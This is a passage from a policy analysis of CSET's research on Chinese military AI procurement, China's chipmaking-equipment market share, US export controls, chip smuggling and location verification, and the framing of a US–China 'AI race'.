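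The study doesn't rank the PLA's priorities by number of requests, because many requests were vague or covered several tasks. It is also uncertain how much of the material is about AI. In requests about space, "algorithm" may mean a calculation of a satellite's orbit, and the Chinese word for "target" can refer to any object a sensor is meant to detect. The study generally included such cases, so it probably makes the PLA's interest in AI look somewhat broader than it is.

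### Secret purchases and closed databases

Public notices leave out the most sensitive purchases. About a quarter of the 66,207 notices of all kinds in the 2021 collection were marked confidential or secret and gave few details, and other projects probably never appeared in the collection. This limits any conclusion about the PLA's most advanced systems. If a category has few public contracts, the PLA may consider it unimportant or may be keeping its purchases secret.

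An award also doesn't prove that the supplier delivered the product or that it worked. Fedasiuk and colleagues treat awards as a sign of capability, which goes too far without evidence from tests or use. Requests are even weaker evidence, because the PLA may never find a supplier. Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell which requests led to working systems. The studies are good evidence of what the PLA is interested in and who wants its business, but poor evidence of what it could do in a war.

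This research has also become harder to check. For the 2021 study, CSET put its raw award data on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. The requests behind the 2026 study are no longer online. Because the documents are sensitive, Probasco and colleagues don't cite them individually, so outside researchers have to ask CSET about its sources.

China had already begun to restrict other sources. In 2023 foreign users lost access to parts of Chinese databases of company records and academic papers. The Wall Street Journal reported in May of that year that American think-tank studies based on open Chinese sources were part of the reason, so researchers who publish detailed findings from such sources risk losing access to them. CSET was still able to study military purchasing, and its next two studies used notices published up to December 2024.

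### How much chipmaking equipment does China sell?

The PLA's interest in American chips raises the question of how soon China could make its own, which depends partly on whether Chinese companies can build chipmaking equipment. ETO's Supply Chain Explorer tracks this through market shares. A country's share is the percentage of worldwide revenue from a type of machine that goes to its companies. CSET takes the data from TechInsights, a market research firm that asks equipment makers for their revenue and fills gaps with public information and modelling.

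Mattson Technology is based in the United States, but its sales count towards China's share because a Chinese state-backed investor bought it in 2016. Mattson is the largest supplier of dry stripping tools, which remove leftover light-sensitive coating from wafers, and China's 35 percent share of that market depends heavily on it. The market is small, at about $300 million in 2024. China's 11 percent share of the $18.5 billion market for dry etching tools is worth far more, roughly $2 billion.

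In July 2025 CSET published an analysis of how these shares had changed from 2019 to 2024.

| Equipment | What it does | China's market share, 2019–2024 | Largest supplier in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Coats wafers with very thin layers | From 2% to 7% | United States, 61% |
| Etch and clean | Cuts patterns into wafers and removes residue | From under 3% to almost 9% | United States, 59% of dry etching |
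| Chemical mechanical planarization | Flattens wafers | Up 8 percentage points | United States, 60% |
| Lithography | Prints circuit patterns | Almost unchanged | Netherlands, 79% |
| Advanced packaging | Prepares chips to be joined closely together | Up 4 points, to 7% | United States, 65% |
| Test | Checks that chips work | Up 5 points | China, 69% of linear and discrete testers |

China made its gains mostly in the less demanding kinds of equipment. It had less than 1 percent of the market for atomic layer deposition, the most advanced way of coating wafers. Its share was only 4 percent even for i-line lithography machines, which factories use for older types of chip. A chip factory needs every step to work, so progress in etching can't make up for a lack of advanced lithography machines.

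CSET warns that market share lags behind innovation and shouldn't be used to judge what a company can build. Market share could understate Chinese ability, because a company may have a working prototype years before factories buy it in large numbers, and because the data leave out tools that a conglomerate makes only for its own use. It could also overstate that ability, because Chinese factories that can't buy the best foreign tools may settle for worse domestic ones. The data don't show where each machine was sold, so it's unclear how much of the growth came from sales to such factories.

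In 2025 CSET expected the growth to continue. Chinese companies would probably spend some of their new revenue on research and move into more advanced equipment, with further help from state funds. CSET also thought that gains in advanced packaging, which matters increasingly for AI chips, could make China an important supplier of packaging tools.

CSET's September 2026 update supports only part of this. Chinese companies gained market share in fabrication tools, which make the chips on the wafer, but lost share in the major categories of assembly, test and packaging tools. The 2025 analysis had described testing as technically easier than fabrication, so the losses suggest that China will not necessarily take over the simpler markets first and then move to harder ones.

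The fall in market share in the new figures doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese packaging and testing companies are selling less. Foreign suppliers may have grown faster because demand for AI chips brought them a surge of orders. Even so, it now seems reasonable to expect steady gains only in fabrication tools.

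## How has the work been used in arguments over export controls and an AI race?

Well before October 2022, when Washington restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to all of China, CSET's researchers were debating how the United States should use China's dependence on foreign suppliers for the best chips. Their main early proposal was to deny China the machines for making advanced chips while continuing to sell it the chips. The government went further, and both sides of the resulting dispute can find support in CSET's work.

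### Early advice on controls

Imbrie and colleagues were the most cautious. They accepted in January 2020 that Washington could hold back China's technology industry by cutting off vital supplies, but expected considerable damage to American companies that depended on Chinese customers. Overusing export controls could also help foreign competitors or push American companies to move operations abroad. When the United States acted alone and substitutes were available, China had usually found a way around them quickly. Controls were more likely to work on technology that nobody else could supply.

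Saif Khan, a CSET research fellow, tried to identify that technology. In *AI Chips* (2020), he and Alexander Mann explained that doing the same AI work on older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more. Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) noted that Chinese factories could not make leading chips without foreign lithography machines, the most advanced of which came only from the Dutch company ASML. Khan wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to restrict such machines together. For the chips themselves, he favoured narrower controls on military buyers and on abusive uses such as mass surveillance. Other Chinese customers could keep buying, which would keep China dependent on suppliers able to cut it off.

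In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Carrick Flynn advised against new controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and datasets without military uses, because people can easily copy them and much of the material is already public. He considered chipmaking machines a much better target because they are large and expensive, and few companies make them.

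| What to control | CSET advice, 2020–2021 | American policy since October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Restrict advanced lithography jointly with the Netherlands and Japan | Broad limits on equipment for advanced factories; Dutch and Japanese controls followed in 2023 |
| AI chips | Block military buyers and abusive uses, but sell to others | Licences for sales of the most powerful chips to anyone in China; looser treatment of some chips since 2025 |
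| Software, algorithms and data | Leave general-purpose tools and non-military data alone | A January 2025 rule covered some trained models; the Trump administration dropped it that May |

The 2022 rules set limits on a chip's computing speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. The company then designed versions for China with slower connections, and a year later the Commerce Department changed the limits to cover them. The equipment rules, which applied to Chinese factories making advanced processors and memory, resembled what Khan had proposed. The chip rules gave up much of the Chinese dependence he had hoped to preserve, because they cut off ordinary commercial buyers as well as the military.

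### Routes to policymakers

CSET's researchers had plenty of access to the people making these decisions. CSET reports that Khan testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on competition with China. Hanna Dohmen later appeared before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. CSET has submitted formal advice on AI policy that included measures to protect technology from illicit transfer.

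The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cited CSET's research on chips in its final report of March 2021, which urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to deny China advanced lithography machines. Matheny, CSET's founding director, was one of the commissioners. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan cited a CSET translation of a Chinese AI policy.

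Several staff members went into government. According to CSET, Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, became senior director for technology and national security under President Biden. He held that post when the October 2022 rules came out. Matheny and Khan also joined the Biden administration.

This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show that CSET caused the rules. The administration may have hired these people because it already agreed with them. American officials also had the central idea before CSET existed. In 2018 the first Trump administration began pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping its most advanced lithography machine to China. If the chip rules had followed CSET's papers, they would probably have been narrower. CSET's researchers most likely supplied detail and arguments for a policy that already had powerful supporters.

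### Have the controls worked?

Those who think the controls work say that China still can't make enough advanced chips. CSET's figures support them, showing that China's share of the lithography market has barely moved. The PLA's requests for American-designed chips also support them. According to CSET, Sam Bresnick, who works there, has argued that relaxing the controls would undermine America's long-term technological advantage.

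Smuggling is also evidence that the controls have some effect, since buyers would have little reason to smuggle chips if they could easily get comparable ones at home. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100) into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations described nearly 300,000 diverted or missing chips, roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself.

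The same figures show how poorly the controls keep restricted chips out of China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that the company had followed the rules.

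Critics' more basic objection is that controls encourage China to replace American products. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argued in its 2024 series *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that controls give Chinese factories a reason to buy domestic tools and suppliers elsewhere a reason to remove American parts from theirs. American companies then lose revenue that would have paid for research. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after Washington began requiring an export licence in April 2025 for the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for China. Chatham House, a London institute, adds in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that better algorithms and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

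Since 2025 the Trump administration has partly tested the substitution argument by loosening the controls. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, a deal that Jacob Feldgoise discussed in the press, according to CSET. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that the looser controls did not appear to be slowing China's drive to replace American technology.

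China's government has been limiting purchases too. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in late November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. So American controls no longer explain all of Nvidia's lost Chinese sales. But Beijing may be holding back partly because it expects Washington to reverse its policy again, in which case the earlier controls are still encouraging substitution.

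CSET's market shares can't settle this dispute. China was already trying to build up its own chip industry before 2022, and Imbrie and colleagues observed that its determination grew after the US added Huawei and another telecoms company, ZTE, to the Entity List. Chinese toolmakers would probably have grown without the later controls, and the market shares don't show by how much. They also don't measure lost revenue, because an American company can lose market share and still earn more in a growing market. They don't show how many AI chips China can make, either. A count of Huawei's chips could overstate that number, since the company allegedly obtained more than 2 million from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

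The case that the controls have limited China's computing power is fairly strong. The claim that they have sped up substitution is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of that effect, and a decision to tighten or relax the controls depends on it.

### Tracking exported chips

CSET's latest work on the subject is about enforcement. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Dohmen, covers location verification, which means checking whether an exported chip is in a country where it is allowed. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching its user, and smugglers can divert it at each sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and occasional overseas checks to catch them.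 The bureau has very little money for the job, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The researchers compared physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, ping-based verification, met all four conditions. Satellite positioning and methods that infer a chip's location from its network connections did not.

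In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down its location. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The chip must also prove its identity with a secret key, or another chip could answer in its place.

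A worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 of these servers, according to CSET figures quoted in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). CSET considered three ways for the chip to sign its replies. Ordinary software is cheapest but least secure, while new hardware is most secure but can't cover chips already sold. CSET recommended firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, as a compromise.

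They simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find and at what cost. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The result is strong, but it depends on the range of assumptions they chose. They did not know the true amount of smuggling, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 percent remains hidden.

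CSET recommends ping-based checks supplemented by a small number of physical inspections. Automatic checks can cover many chips repeatedly, while inspectors investigate suspicious cases, such as a missing reply to a ping, which may mean only that a data centre has lost its connection. Feldgoise doesn't expect any system to stop smuggling completely, but he hopes the checks will give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive.

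Mark Dalton, writing for the R Street Institute, thinks the plan would create new security weaknesses. The chip's key sits in a protected area meant to be isolated, and he argues that connecting this area to a tracking network would expose sensitive computing to attack. The servers would also be targets, and smugglers could keep chips near a border where the location estimates are ambiguous. He accepts that tracking is feasible but says supporters have done little work on the trade-offs. The objection is serious because most of the customers who would bear the added risk are law-abiding.

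Location checks also cannot prevent remote access, because a chip in an approved Malaysian data centre will pass every test even if a Chinese company is renting it over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology calls such access a "path of least resistance" around the export rules, and in February 2026 Congress was considering a bill to restrict it.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification. CSET's study came out more than a year later, so it informs the debate over the bill but can't have inspired it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered exports and lets it choose among several kinds, including periodic site audits. Rehman,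 who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a smuggler might have time to move chips before an inspector arrives.

The bill's options also include statements by the companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's word alone seems unlikely to meet CSET's conditions. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could carry them out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says site audits could address one practical worry by covering data centres with no internet connection.

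The Chip Security Act is not law as of early December 2026. Congressional negotiators are considering it for the annual defence bill, and Rehman expects that bill's final text this month. Most sales of the best American chips to China remain forbidden, though Washington allows approved sales of the H200. CSET reports that a separate House bill would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same. Khan recommended something close to this in 2021.

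### Is there an AI race?

Much of the support for these controls rests on the belief that the two countries are in a race. CSET's 2019 estimate of Chinese spending was an early argument against alarm. CSET said that China was spending heavily on AI research, but "perhaps not as heavily as some have thought", and reporters used the estimate to question the popular $70 billion figure. CSET's later projection of China's lead in science and engineering doctorates could instead support alarm.

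*Mainframes* (2020), by Imbrie and three CSET colleagues, analysed the language of more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI published over seven years. The number of articles that presented AI as a competition rose, but their share fell because coverage of other themes grew faster. The idea of a race was therefore less dominant in public writing than its critics might have assumed. The study couldn't show how much the idea influenced officials, who may read only a few articles.

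The idea of an AI race now influences American policymakers. The Trump administration named its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race". At the December 2026 hearing on Nvidia, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

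In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gave a more careful argument that a lead in AI could be decisive. He raised the possibility that the first country to get advanced AI systems could use them to help build better ones, turning a temporary lead into a lasting one. In his view, export controls could determine which country gets there first because training such systems takes enormous numbers of chips.

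### Other paths

CSET's recent work challenges the assumption that both countries are pursuing the same goal. For example, *China's Embodied AI*, by William Hannas and three colleagues, describes China as pursuing AI-controlled robots and drones partly for commercial reasons and partly as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. American companies have mostly tried to reach AGI through large models. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) similarly puts the United States ahead in software and AI agents and China ahead in physical AI. There is good evidence that China's strategy is different, but it doesn't show whether robots will lead to AGI.

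Owen Daniels and Dohmen made a related argument in Foreign Affairs in July 2025, writing that Chinese companies can gain influence abroad by releasing advanced open models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, even if they don't have the best model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) connects this openness to China's industrial strength. According to CSET, the center's Jack Corrigan had warned in December 2024 that Washington's emphasis on large models from big companies could stifle other kinds of innovation.

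In a 2026 publication listed under Compete, CSET combines these arguments. It says the rivalry is "entering a new phase" in which the two countries increasingly compete to influence the global AI ecosystem, and it treats national security as only one part of a broader competition. On this view, it matters a great deal whose models and chips other countries adopt. Many governments also now want to develop and control AI themselves.

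Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, also rejects the idea of a single finish line in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). Chan told Congress that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI. The disagreement is largely about whether it does. If AI soon greatly speeds up its own development, an American lead of a few months could grow into one China can't close. But cheap Chinese models that are nearly as good may win more users than the best American ones if progress keeps spreading quickly.

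Chip controls matter on either view, but for different reasons. Amodei's argument is about the chips needed to train the strongest models. For those who care more about adoption, the chips that run models for customers are just as important, including chips outside China. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread. Selling more chips to friendly countries could therefore strengthen both American hardware companies and Chinese AI companies.
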